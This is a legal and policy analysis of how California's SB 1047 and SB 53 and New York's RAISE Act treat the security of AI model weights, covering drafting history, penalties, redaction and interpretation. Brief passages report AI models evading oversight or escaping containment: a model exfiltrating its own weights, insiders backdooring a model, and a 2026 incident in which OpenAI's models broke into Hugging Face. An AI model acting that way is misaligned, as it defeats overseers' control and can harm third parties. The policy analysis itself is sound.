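The June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the bill's shutdown requirement as a constant source of worry for open-source developers. The Chamber of Commerce warned that developers might have to build a shutdown ability into their models and be held responsible for uses they couldn't control, which would make it harder to release models openly. The committee responded by limiting the shutdown requirement to models and copies under the developer's control.

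In August, open-source developers also won a permanent $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, below which a person had no obligations. Calvin adds that only a person's own spending on fine-tuning counted toward the threshold, not earlier fine-tuning of the open model by others. These changes released smaller companies from any duty to protect their fine-tuned weights. This reduced security only a little for companies that had started from an open-weight model, because a thief could already download the original.

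Other August amendments affected how the state would learn about a developer's security:

- Wiener eliminated the Frontier Model Division. Developers would have sent it their full safety and security protocols, which under the new text the attorney general had to request.
- The yearly certification became a "statement of compliance", no longer made under penalty of perjury.
- The start of mandatory outside audits moved from 2028 to 2026, and the rules for auditors became binding.

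The earlier audits were a gain for security, but losing the Division was a setback. It would have been a specialized office that regularly received complete security plans, whereas the attorney general's staff would have had to know when to ask for one.

### From deleting the weights to fining the developer

The February text also mentioned weights in its section on remedies. It required the attorney general to sue if they had reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the act. A court could then order a full shutdown or the "deletion of the covered model and the weights utilized in that model". Deletion orders and other orders to prevent further violations were allowed only in response to harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The bill placed no such condition on fines, which could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation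 and 30 percent for later ones.

These remedies were still in the bill in June, when Wiener promised to rework enforcement with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. The August amendments nearly reversed the arrangement. The large fines now required harm, theft of property or an imminent threat, while the enrolled text listed court orders with no condition. The February wording that the attorney general "shall" sue became "may". The enrolled text also based the fines on the cost of computing power alone, excluding other development costs such as data.

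Calvin cautions that court orders would still have been hard to get. California law already allows them only for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he calls "high but reachable". Poor protection of a dangerous model's weights might well have met that bar, since no court can recall a stolen copy.

The August amendments also removed deletion and shutdown from the list of remedies, although the enrolled text still allowed "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". This was probably the least important loss for weight security. Deleting a poorly guarded model would prevent its theft, but a judge could usually achieve the same by ordering better defenses. After a theft, deletion would have destroyed only the developer's copy.

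## From the veto to a disclosure bill

SB 1047 would have required developers to protect model weights. SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, instead requires them to describe how they protect the weights. Newsom did not object to SB 1047's security requirement in the passages of his veto message that legislative staff later quoted. The idea of disclosure came mainly from a group of experts he convened after the veto, and negotiations in the summer of 2025 settled how much developers would have to disclose.

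### Newsom's reasons for the veto

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on July 16, quotes the veto message at length. Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not it was used in a risky setting or with sensitive data. He wanted regulation to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing, and to keep pace with the technology.

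The quoted passages do not mention cybersecurity or model weights. The complaint about stringent standards could extend to the security duty, which applied to every covered model regardless of its use. But it is a weak argument against protecting weights, because even if a company used a powerful model only to summarize emails, a thief could use the stolen weights for anything the model can do.

Newsom also did not argue in these passages that developers should disclose their practices instead of meeting requirements. He wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted", called for "proactive guardrails", and rejected the view that California has no role in regulating AI's national security implications. A revised bill with a security duty could have been consistent with all of this.

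### The Working Group's case for transparency

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published its final report on June 17, 2025. It endorsed no specific bill but promoted a "trust, but verify" approach, according to *What They Are Saying*, a press release Senator Scott Wiener's office issued the week after SB 53 passed.

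The group favored disclosure because developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. It compared them to tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. It argued that lawmakers and outside experts could make better decisions if developers had to publish their risk assessments and safeguards. The group also expected disclosure to push companies to compete on safety, because outsiders could verify each company's measures and scrutinize any company that fell behind.

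The group did not think transparency alone was enough. Developers can disclose only what they know, and the report called them "simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology". It therefore recommended independent evaluations. It also suggested wider protection for whistleblowers, since an employee may see a company break its own safety policy without breaking any law.

This reasoning applies less well to weight security than to testing for dangerous capabilities. An outside scientist can repeat a published test of whether a model helps people make weapons, but nobody can test a company's defenses from a public description, and a complete description would help attackers. The report partly acknowledged this by distinguishing general information about risks, which companies can safely publish, from details of "concrete vulnerabilities", which they should disclose carefully and share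 first with those able to fix them.

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) includes a letter from the advocacy group Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, which wrote that the bill's requirements on cybersecurity policies "directly mirror recommendations in the Report." But the passages that supporters, opponents and legislative staff quoted from the report do not discuss the theft of weights. The report's influence is therefore easier to see in the security clause's use of a duty to disclose than in what the clause covers.

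### From a statement of intent to a safety protocol

*Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) began on January 7 as a one-sentence statement of the California Legislature's intent to pass a law. The law would "establish safeguards" for the development of frontier models and build the state's capacity to use AI, possibly drawing on the Working Group's findings. This text did not mention weights or security, and "safeguards" could have meant either a duty to protect or a duty to disclose.

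The February version was largely a whistleblower bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). In July, Wiener announced that he was expanding it into "a broader effort to boost transparency" and support the AI industry. LegiScan dates the new text to July 8, three weeks after the Working Group's final report. Encode, another sponsor, issued a press release in which Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action described the bill's safety and transparency protections as "recommended by Gov. Newsom's AI commission".

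The July 8 text required a large developer to write, implement and publish a safety and security protocol. SB 1047 had used the same name for its safety plan. The protocol had to describe several topics "in specific detail", including the developer's "cybersecurity practices and how the large developer secures unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

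The Assembly privacy committee had deleted model weights from SB 1047's security clause a year earlier. The new bill's clause included them again, but it only required developers to describe how they protected the weights. Unlike SB 1047, it did not require the protections to be "reasonable" and "appropriate in light of the risks". It covered threats from both insiders and outsiders but no longer mentioned advanced persistent threats, so a developer did not have to explain whether its defenses could stop a state intelligence service.

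The word "unreleased" was in the clause by July 8. It was probably added that day, when the bill expanded from whistleblowing to safety protocols, although LegiScan lists earlier amended versions from February 27, March 27 and May 23. The committee's analyses give no reason for the word. It was most likely included because a developer cannot prevent the transfer of weights that anyone can already download. SB 1047 handled this problem by covering only copies "controlled by the developer". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made a similar allowance for open-weight models in a July 2025 clause on shutdowns.

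### Adding an auditor in July

At the July 16 hearing, the committee left the wording on model weights unchanged but strengthened the provisions around it, with Wiener's agreement. The most important addition was a yearly independent audit, starting in 2030. The auditor would report whether the developer had substantially complied with its protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to judge compliance. The amendments also banned materially false or misleading statements about compliance and set penalties of up to $10 million for repeated knowing violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

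The committee's staff made the strongest case for outside checks in SB 53's legislative record. They compared a developer that assesses itself to a student who grades their own exam, and argued that accountability should not wait for a catastrophe. Critics had told the Working Group that the market for AI audits was immature. The staff answered that government can help such a market grow, and the 2030 start date gave it four years to do so.

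Even so, the staff did not propose restoring a security standard. The auditor would have checked whether a developer followed its own document, so a company with a clear but weak plan for guarding its weights would have passed as long as it followed the plan. Under SB 1047, the auditor would have had to judge whether the protections were reasonable.

### The September rewrite

The Assembly amended the bill again on September 2 and September 5. By the second date, a "frontier AI framework" had replaced the safety and security protocol, and the weight clause had taken its final form:

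| Text | Wording on weights | Detail required | Developers covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 7, 2025 | None | None | None |
| July 8 | "cybersecurity practices and how the large developer secures unreleased model weights" | "in specific detail" | Those that had trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations |
| July 16 (committee amendments) | Unchanged | Unchanged | The same, if yearly revenue exceeded $100 million |
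| September 5 | "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" | How the developer "approaches" them | The same, if yearly revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million |

The July and September clauses both refer to "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists the enacted law's framework topics with the September wording, so the clause did not change again before Newsom signed the bill.

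The main change to the clause was the removal of "in specific detail", so a developer could now describe its general approach. The September version also required a developer to describe only the practices that secure its weights, whereas the July version had covered its other cybersecurity practices too. This narrowing probably matters less, because most of the defenses on a company's network also help protect the weights stored there.

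Two changes went the other way. The September text required developers to "comply with" their frameworks as well as implement them, which made the duty to follow the document more explicit. It also added a topic, the developer's approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices. If a standards body publishes a good standard for protecting weights, a developer will have to explain its approach to such standards but can still decline to adopt that one.

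Changes to the surrounding provisions weakened the clause more. The second staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), prepared by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on September 11, lists them as concessions made "to address opposition concerns". The changes removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and ended whistleblower protection for contractors, including outside testers who might discover that a company was not following its own security plan.

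The September text also narrowed the requirement to report thefts. Under the July text, any unauthorized access to a foundation model's weights, or any theft of them, was a critical safety incident, which the developer had to report to the attorney general within 15 days. Under the September text, such access or theft counted only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The state might therefore not learn of a theft until someone had used the weights to hurt people, too late to warn other developers about the method of attack.

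The staff's descriptions of the bill also changed. In July they wrote that the safety protocol would ensure "a baseline standard of safety practices". In the corresponding sentence in September, they wrote that the framework would ensure "a baseline standard of transparency for their processes". The September wording describes both versions of the bill more accurately, since neither set a minimum level of safety.

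### Which reasons are on record

Legislative staff described SB 53 as generally favoring transparency over standards. In July the committee's staff called the bill narrower than SB 1047 and wrote that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans. The Senate's floor analysis says the bill requires publication rather than "dictating safety standards". By September the Assembly's floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), called the approach "extremely light-touch".

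The clearest example in the July analysis is shutdowns. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, while SB 53, as amended that month, required them only to disclose whether they could. The security duty changed in the same way, but the staff did not discuss that change separately. They presumably saw it as part of the general move to transparency.

The evidence is better for why "in specific detail" disappeared. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected to the weight clause in particular, arguing that it would help attackers. They compared it to a bank posting online its camera layout, its guards' procedures and how often it empties the vault. In September they thanked Wiener for changing the level of detail required.

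It is less clear who asked for the other concessions. Wiener said at the September hearing that he had worked on the amendments with stakeholders "including the administration" (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Adam Billen of Encode also credited negotiations with the governor's administration. Neither said who wanted to remove the audits or limit the reporting of thefts.

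Wiener's reason for giving up the security duty must also be inferred. The simplest explanation is that he needed Newsom's signature. The legislature had passed SB 1047 but Newsom vetoed it, and a bill based on the report of Newsom's own experts would be harder for him to reject. This seems to have worked, as Newsom's signing statement presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

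### Was disclosure the better choice?

Supporters of SB 53 argued that it would make voluntary promises binding. Wiener told the September hearing that the large labs had all committed to safety measures and that the bill called for transparency about them. Billen said it would be the first law to hold companies to such promises. Anthropic said that without the bill, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. This is a good argument for weight security, which is expensive and mostly invisible to customers. But making promises binding does more to keep companies from weakening strong defenses than to improve defenses that were weak to begin with.

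Anthropic also contrasted SB 53's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. That description does not fit SB 1047's security clause well, since the clause let developers choose their own measures.

Wiener's office pointed out another advantage of publication. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency, whereas SB 53's disclosures are more general but public. Public disclosure helps with most safety practices because outside experts can criticize a weak plan. The tradeoff is worse for weight security, because a regulator could privately review details that no company should publish.

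The trade groups' bank analogy identified a real weakness, but it was somewhat unfair to the July text, which allowed developers to redact whatever was necessary to protect their cybersecurity. A duty to protect the weights, checked through confidential audits, largely avoids the weakness because an auditor can examine the defenses without publishing them. Instead of proposing this, the trade groups argued in September that developers should not have to disclose cybersecurity information at all, which would have left the weight clause requiring almost nothing.

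The Legislature acknowledged that transparency would not be enough. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a collection of AI laws, reproduces the enacted finding that the Legislature intends "to create more transparency" but that collective safety will also depend in part on developers. In the July draft of this finding, the Legislature expected developers to take "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

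## What SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow

SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, requires every large frontier developer to write a frontier AI framework, implement it, "comply with" it and publish it where people can easily find it. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics. One of these, the seventh, is the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

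The developer therefore has to describe its practices and follow that description, but it doesn't have to meet any minimum level of security. Law firms' summaries can suggest a slightly stricter requirement. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists "implementing cybersecurity practices" among the processes a framework must cover, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) uses the same verb. That wording implies that the developer has practices to implement, whereas the statute's verb, "approaches", also allows the developer to do very little.

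### What the clause covers

SB 1047 would have required administrative, technical and physical protections. SB 53 refers only to "cybersecurity practices", which it doesn't define. Rules for staff probably count as cybersecurity practices, because the act defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risks. Physical protections such as locks and guards are less certain to count. A developer could argue that they aren't cybersecurity, even though someone could steal the weights by taking a storage drive.

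"Modification" covers tampering. For example, an insider could secretly retrain a model to obey hidden instructions, and the company might then sell it without knowing it had been changed. "Transfer" covers theft, since someone who copies the files to an outside computer has transferred them even if the originals stay where they were. It probably also covers accidents, such as an employee uploading weights to a public website by mistake, since nobody authorized the transfer.

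The word "unauthorized" gives the developer some control over the scope of its duty, because the developer decides who is authorized. If a developer lets every engineer download the weights, those downloads are authorized, and its framework has little to describe until an engineer passes the files to someone else.

"Internal or external parties" covers everyone from office cleaners to foreign intelligence services, so a developer must address threats from its own staff as well as from hackers. This matters because an insider may already have the access a hacker is looking for. But the clause doesn't specify types of attacker, so a framework can list defenses without making clear which attackers they would stop.

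### What it leaves out

Someone who breaks into a developer's network and runs a model there, perhaps to plan a cyberattack, misuses the model without modifying or transferring its weights. So does an employee who uses an internal version that lacks safety filters for a private purpose. SB 1047's clause covered both cases with the words "unauthorized access" and "misuse".

SB 53 uses broader wording in its definition of a critical safety incident, which includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" model weights. The framework clause has equivalents for modification and exfiltration but not for access, so a developer that described only how it prevents tampering and copying would probably satisfy the clause.

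It is also unclear whether the clause covers a model that sends its own weights elsewhere. In ordinary legal usage a "party" is a person or an organization, so a developer could reasonably treat such an escape as outside the clause. Another item on the list partly fills this gap by requiring developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". A developer might therefore discuss escapes in its framework without describing any barrier that would keep the weights from leaving.

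The clause also doesn't cover distillation, in which a rival sends a model many questions and trains another model on the replies. The rival gains some of the original model's abilities without obtaining its weights.

### Does "unreleased" cover a model sold online?

Customers who use a closed model online never receive its weights. The clause covers those weights, which are among the most valuable files a developer owns, only if they count as "unreleased."

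SB 53 defines twelve terms for its framework provisions, including "model weight" and "deploy", but not "release" or "unreleased". Skadden and Davis Wright Tremaine repeat the word "unreleased" in their summaries without explaining it. Two readings of the word are plausible.

Under one reading, which could be called the launch reading, weights stop being unreleased when the company launches the model. This matches everyday speech, in which a company "releases" a model by putting it online. The act also gives this reading some support. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, and the report must give the model's "release date". Deploying includes making a model available to others for "use", so offering it as an online service counts.

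Under the publication reading, weights are unreleased until the developer makes the files public. "Model weight" is a defined term, so "unreleased" most naturally describes the weights rather than the model. If legislators had meant only models not yet on the market, they could have written "undeployed", since the law defines "deploy".

The publication reading also fits the clause's purpose better. A developer can't protect weights it has published, but it can still prevent the theft of a model it sells online. Under the launch reading, a company's duty to describe its security would end just as it began copying the weights to many more servers to handle customers' requests. The Legislature directed courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. The act's definition of a critical safety incident also covers the weights of any frontier model, whether or not it is on sale. The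 publication reading is probably right, but a developer that relied on the launch reading would have a respectable argument.

Private copies are harder to classify, even if "release" means publication. If a developer lets a bank run a model on the bank's own computers under a confidentiality agreement, an outsider has the weights but the public still can't get them. The weights are best treated as unreleased, since a leak from the bank would do the same damage as a leak from the developer. It is less clear how much the developer must write about the bank's security, because the framework describes the developer's own approach.

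A developer can remove doubt about which weights its framework covers by describing there how it protects all the weights it hasn't published. It must then comply with that description, whatever "unreleased" means in the statute. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this duty doesn't cover "unreleased".

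### Which developers must publish a framework

SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to publish a framework. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material changes. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

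Because affiliates' revenue counts, a research laboratory with no sales of its own is covered if it belongs to a big technology company. An independent startup could raise billions of dollars and train a model as capable as any other, yet have no duty to describe its security until the year after its own revenue exceeds the threshold. An article in Lawfare defends this arrangement, arguing that it places the heaviest burdens on the most powerful and potentially riskiest companies. That is roughly true today, because frontier training is expensive and the companies that do it tend to have large revenues. But a model's weights are just as dangerous when stolen from a company with little revenue.

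Smaller frontier developers must publish basic transparency reports and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. However, the act's penalty section applies only to large frontier developers. If a smaller developer lied about the security of its weights, it would violate SB 53, but the attorney general would have to seek a fine under other laws.

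The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 53 dropped SB 1047's requirement to have cybersecurity protections in place before training. This matters less for an established company, because its framework is already in force when it starts training its next model. But the act may not cover partly trained models. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a model weight as a number in a frontier model. Under a literal reading, a model's saved copies don't contain "model weights" until training passes that threshold. If a developer plans to use 2 × 10^26 operations, the clause wouldn't cover any copy saved in the first half of the run.

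A court might not read the definition so strictly. The act refers to a person who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which suggests that a model can count as one during training. The gap also shrinks as training runs grow. A run of 10^27 operations passes the threshold a tenth of the way through, when a copy is worth much less than the finished model.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI proposed that the law more clearly cover frontier models during training and evaluation. The company also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, to stop models from getting around internal security controls. It made the request after its own models broke into Hugging Face, an incident that triggered none of the law's disclosure rules. The proposal was more about containing models than protecting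 weights, but many of the same defenses would do both.

### What developers may keep back

Publishing full details of how a company protects its model weights would help people steal them, so SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish. Redactions must be necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

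Most details of weight security fit at least one of these grounds. A developer could hide the location of its servers, the names of its security products and the number of people with access. It would find it harder to justify removing everything, because some statements, such as that the company limits access to staff who need it, give an attacker almost no information.

Redacted commitments are probably still binding, because the developer must comply with its framework and the redaction rule only limits what it has to show the public. If the complete framework requires a security test every quarter and the published copy hides the schedule, a developer that skips a test has still failed to follow its framework. Internal security policies that were never part of the framework are not binding in this way.

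The redaction rule gives companies a reason to write vague plans, although it was supposed to let them be specific without helping thieves. A company that redacts a detailed plan must tell the public that it removed something, justify the removal and keep the original, which the attorney general could later use as evidence. A cautious lawyer would consider a vague plan safer because it contains nothing to redact.

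State officials don't automatically see the parts of a framework that a developer withholds from the public either. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request a developer's full safety plan. SB 53 has no equivalent for the framework, so the attorney general would have to rely on general investigative powers such as subpoenas. Large developers do send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries cover assessments of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, and a developer could leave theft out of them entirely.

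### From a promise to a penalty

SB 53 does not require developers to check which employees can access their model weights and remove those who no longer need access. A developer could choose to do this every month, once a year, or never.

The choice becomes legally binding when the developer writes it into its framework and publishes the framework on its website. No state office has to approve the framework. The developer must then carry out the monthly check as the framework describes it. Missing one month's check violates the act, even if nobody attempts a theft.

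A large frontier developer also may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether it is implementing or complying with its framework. If the company told customers in April that it follows its framework in full, it could face a claim for that statement as well as one for the missed check. The act excuses a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception might cover an executive who relied on a convincing but false internal report, but probably not one who never asked about the check.

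A separate ban on false statements about catastrophic risk could also apply. The definition of catastrophic risk includes foreseeable and material risks from a developer's "storage" of a model, as well as from its development, use and deployment, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If thieves could use a model to help make a biological weapon, a false claim about how the developer stores its weights might well be a false claim about managing that risk.

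The attorney general can then sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Anthropic cited this when it endorsed the bill, writing that developers would have to "be publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks or face monetary penalties." In one respect SB 53 is tougher than SB 1047, because a developer can be fined just for breaking a commitment in its framework, while SB 1047 allowed its large fines only after harm, theft or an imminent threat.

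The penalties are small, though. A million dollars is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a framework, and probably less than many security measures cost. The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation, which the act doesn't explain, so a developer that skipped its monthly check for a year might have committed one violation or twelve.

The attorney general also has to learn of a violation, most likely from an employee, since an outsider can't see a missed access check. SB 53 protects staff responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes the engineers who guard the weights. They can go to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, for example by breaking its own framework. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report problems anonymously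 inside the company.

In February 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, and OpenAI denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). But only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the act. Cities and counties can't add stricter rules, because the act overrides local laws from 2025 onward that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

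SB 53's penalty section doesn't mention court orders. To make a company fix its security, the attorney general would probably use California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and argue that breaking SB 53 is unlawful. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws in place, which supports this approach.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The claims listed in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) include none under SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opens with OpenAI's alleged failure to contain AI agents during testing, not the theft of weights. The state wants court orders and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI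 over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

### Changing the promise

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It may also revise the framework at any other time, including to change a commitment it finds inconvenient. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The 30-day period in SB 53 starts when a developer changes its framework, not when it changes its practices. The National Law Review summarizes the rule slightly differently, as a duty to update the framework within 30 days of any material change. The difference matters for security because a developer that stops its monthly checks while its framework still requires them is out of compliance at once, and a later revision shouldn't excuse the months in between.

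If the developer revises the framework first, the act seems to let the new version take effect before the public sees it. The developer could drop the monthly check on June 1 and disclose the change on June 30. It needs no permission, and the act sets no standard for its justification. The main restraint is public embarrassment, which may deter a conspicuous retreat, such as no longer defending against state attackers, but few readers would notice a monthly check becoming a yearly one.

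### Would a vague description be enough?

If a developer's framework covered weights with only the sentence "We protect our model weights with industry-standard security," the developer would argue that it had described its approach and that the act requires nothing more. The drafting history supports this argument, since legislators removed an earlier requirement to describe the practices "in specific detail".

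The attorney general could reasonably reply that the clause covers "practices" and the sentence doesn't identify one. A framework also has to consist of documented protocols, which a slogan is not. The California Legislature found that some companies' voluntary reports were not "consistent and sufficient", and called for reporting that is "mandatory, standardized, and objective". The penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document" would also mean little if any document complied.

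A court would probably reject the slogan but accept a short paragraph that named a few real measures, such as encryption, access limits and monitoring, without saying how strong they were. Such a paragraph would tell outsiders little about whether the weights were safe. It would also leave the attorney general little to enforce, because a company that promises to "monitor" access breaks its promise only if it does no monitoring at all.

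A clear description of weak security would probably satisfy the law more easily. Suppose a company wrote that any of its engineers may copy the weights to a laptop, and that it keeps a log of who does. This is a specific practice, and the log would discourage theft somewhat. The Legislature's findings describe "due care" by developers as something safety will depend on, but they don't make it a condition that a framework must meet. A company would be foolish to publish such a plan, since it would invite thieves and give lawyers evidence of negligence after a theft. It would more likely improve its security or describe it less clearly, and SB 53 gives it little reason to choose improvement.

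Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the act as a whole. It scores the law against ten principles for governing AI, including safety and accountability, finds only "partial or vague alignment", and calls the regime "foundational but limited". The scores depend on the choice of principles, and a law built around disclosure was unlikely to do well on a list that includes safety. But the criticism seems fair for weight security, because the clause requires no particular level of detail or protection.

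### What outsiders can check in one company's claims

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported on December 19 that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the document, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers "how we protect model weights", without limiting this to unreleased weights. It added that much of the content "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years".

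Those earlier practices include the company's ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for its more dangerous models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) gives the purpose of the weight-security part as "protecting model weights from being illicitly obtained". The report predates SB 53 and isn't a framework under it, so it binds Anthropic under the act only where the company's framework adopts its contents. It still shows how a developer describes weight security, and its claims, like those in the announcement, can be sorted by who could test them.

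| Claim | Who could check it |
| --- | --- |
| The framework covers how Anthropic protects its weights | Anyone, by reading it |
| Much of the framework grew out of practices Anthropic has followed for years | Anyone can compare it with the company's older policies, but only insiders or investigators can learn whether staff followed them |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, did not need ASL-3 protections | Outside researchers in part, by testing what the model can do |
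| Anthropic took steps to implement the ASL-3 Standard before it had to | Employees, auditors or investigators with access to its systems |
| The standard "aims" to protect the weights from being illicitly obtained | No one |

Nobody can check the last claim because it describes an intention. A theft wouldn't prove it false, since a company can aim to prevent thefts and fail, and the absence of a known theft wouldn't prove that the protections work. If a framework contained only a sentence like this on weights, the attorney general would have almost no way to show a violation.

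Small changes in wording would make such a claim easier to test. If a developer wrote that an outside firm tries to break into its weight storage every year and that it publishes the firm's overall conclusion, the public could check whether it had published one. If it wrote that its servers block any outgoing transfer large enough to carry a full set of weights, outsiders still couldn't verify this, but an employee could tell the attorney general if the block was switched off. SB 53 lets each developer decide whether to include such statements. The act requires developers to describe their approach to "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, but a developer can answer that it doesn't use any for security.

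## What the RAISE Act of 2025 required safety protocols to say

Like SB 53, the RAISE Act of 2025 required large developers to publish a description of their security. SB 53 sets no minimum for the practices described, but the 2025 RAISE text required developers to describe "reasonable" protections and put them into effect. The New York legislature passed this text on June 12, 2025, according to Open States' *S 6953*, and Governor Hochul signed it that December. According to a timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force*, it took effect in March 2026, shortly before Hochul replaced it.

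### The security clause

Section 1421 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), print S6953-B of June 9, required a large developer to implement a written safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. Section 1420's definition required the protocol to set out, among other things, "reasonable" administrative, technical and physical cybersecurity protections, the same three kinds as in SB 1047, for every frontier model "within the large developer's control". These protections, "if successfully implemented", had to "appropriately reduce the risk" of unauthorized access or misuse "leading to critical harm, including by sophisticated actors".

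The clause doesn't mention weights, but copying them without permission is a form of unauthorized access to the model. Much of the wording resembles that of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. The law firm Baker McKenzie writes in *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* that New York modeled its bill on SB 1047. The two differ in the remaining qualifiers.

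The phrase "within the large developer's control" excludes downloaded copies of open-weight models, as SB 1047 did. It probably covers a model that the developer runs on rented servers, because the developer still decides who can use it. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a copy that a customer runs on its own computers, since the developer may control that copy by contract but not in practice.

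Because of the words "if successfully implemented", the plan's adequacy depends on how much its protections would reduce the risk if they worked as described. A theft would therefore not prove that the plan was inadequate, because staff might have carried out a good plan badly, or an unusually capable intruder might have beaten it.

"Appropriately reduce the risk" means the protections didn't have to eliminate it. The act doesn't specify how much reduction is appropriate, but that presumably depends on how dangerous the model is, as under SB 1047.

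The act also doesn't define "sophisticated actors". The term almost certainly includes state intelligence services, even though the clause never mentions advanced persistent threats. SB 1047 required protections suited to a range of risks that included such attackers, while the RAISE text required protections that reduced the risk of access or misuse by these attackers specifically. A plan that dealt only with ordinary criminals would have failed this test, but a plan didn't have to guarantee that it would stop a state.

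### Which intrusions counted

The words "leading to critical harm" narrow the clause considerably. The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer's "use, storage, or release" of a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to come about in one of two ways:

- through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
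- through a model that acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and did what would be a sufficiently serious crime if a person did it.

"Storage" is the key word for weight security, since a thief takes weights that a developer has stored badly. But the definition of critical harm omits some harms that stolen weights could cause. If criminals used a stolen model to plan and carry out an attack on a power grid, directing the model at every step, even $5 billion in damage would not be critical harm, because they wouldn't have used one of the listed weapons and the model wouldn't have acted alone. SB 1047 listed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure separately.

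A commercial rival that steals weights to save on training costs also falls outside the definition. This exclusion matters less in practice, because a developer can't know a thief's plans in advance, and defenses that stop someone who wants to build a weapon also stop a rival.

Harm inflicted by another person, such as a thief, counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced it. A developer could argue that theft followed by a mass-casualty attack is possible but hardly probable, so the security clause didn't require it to plan for one. A court would probably have rejected that argument because it would have left the clause requiring almost nothing.

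SB 1047 left open what a developer owes when no available defense would stop an attack by a major state. The RAISE Act's requirement that the harm be reasonably preventable helps answer that question. If no reasonable security measure could have prevented or reduced the harm, it wasn't critical harm under the act. The developer would have had to take only reasonable measures.

### Describing protections or providing them?

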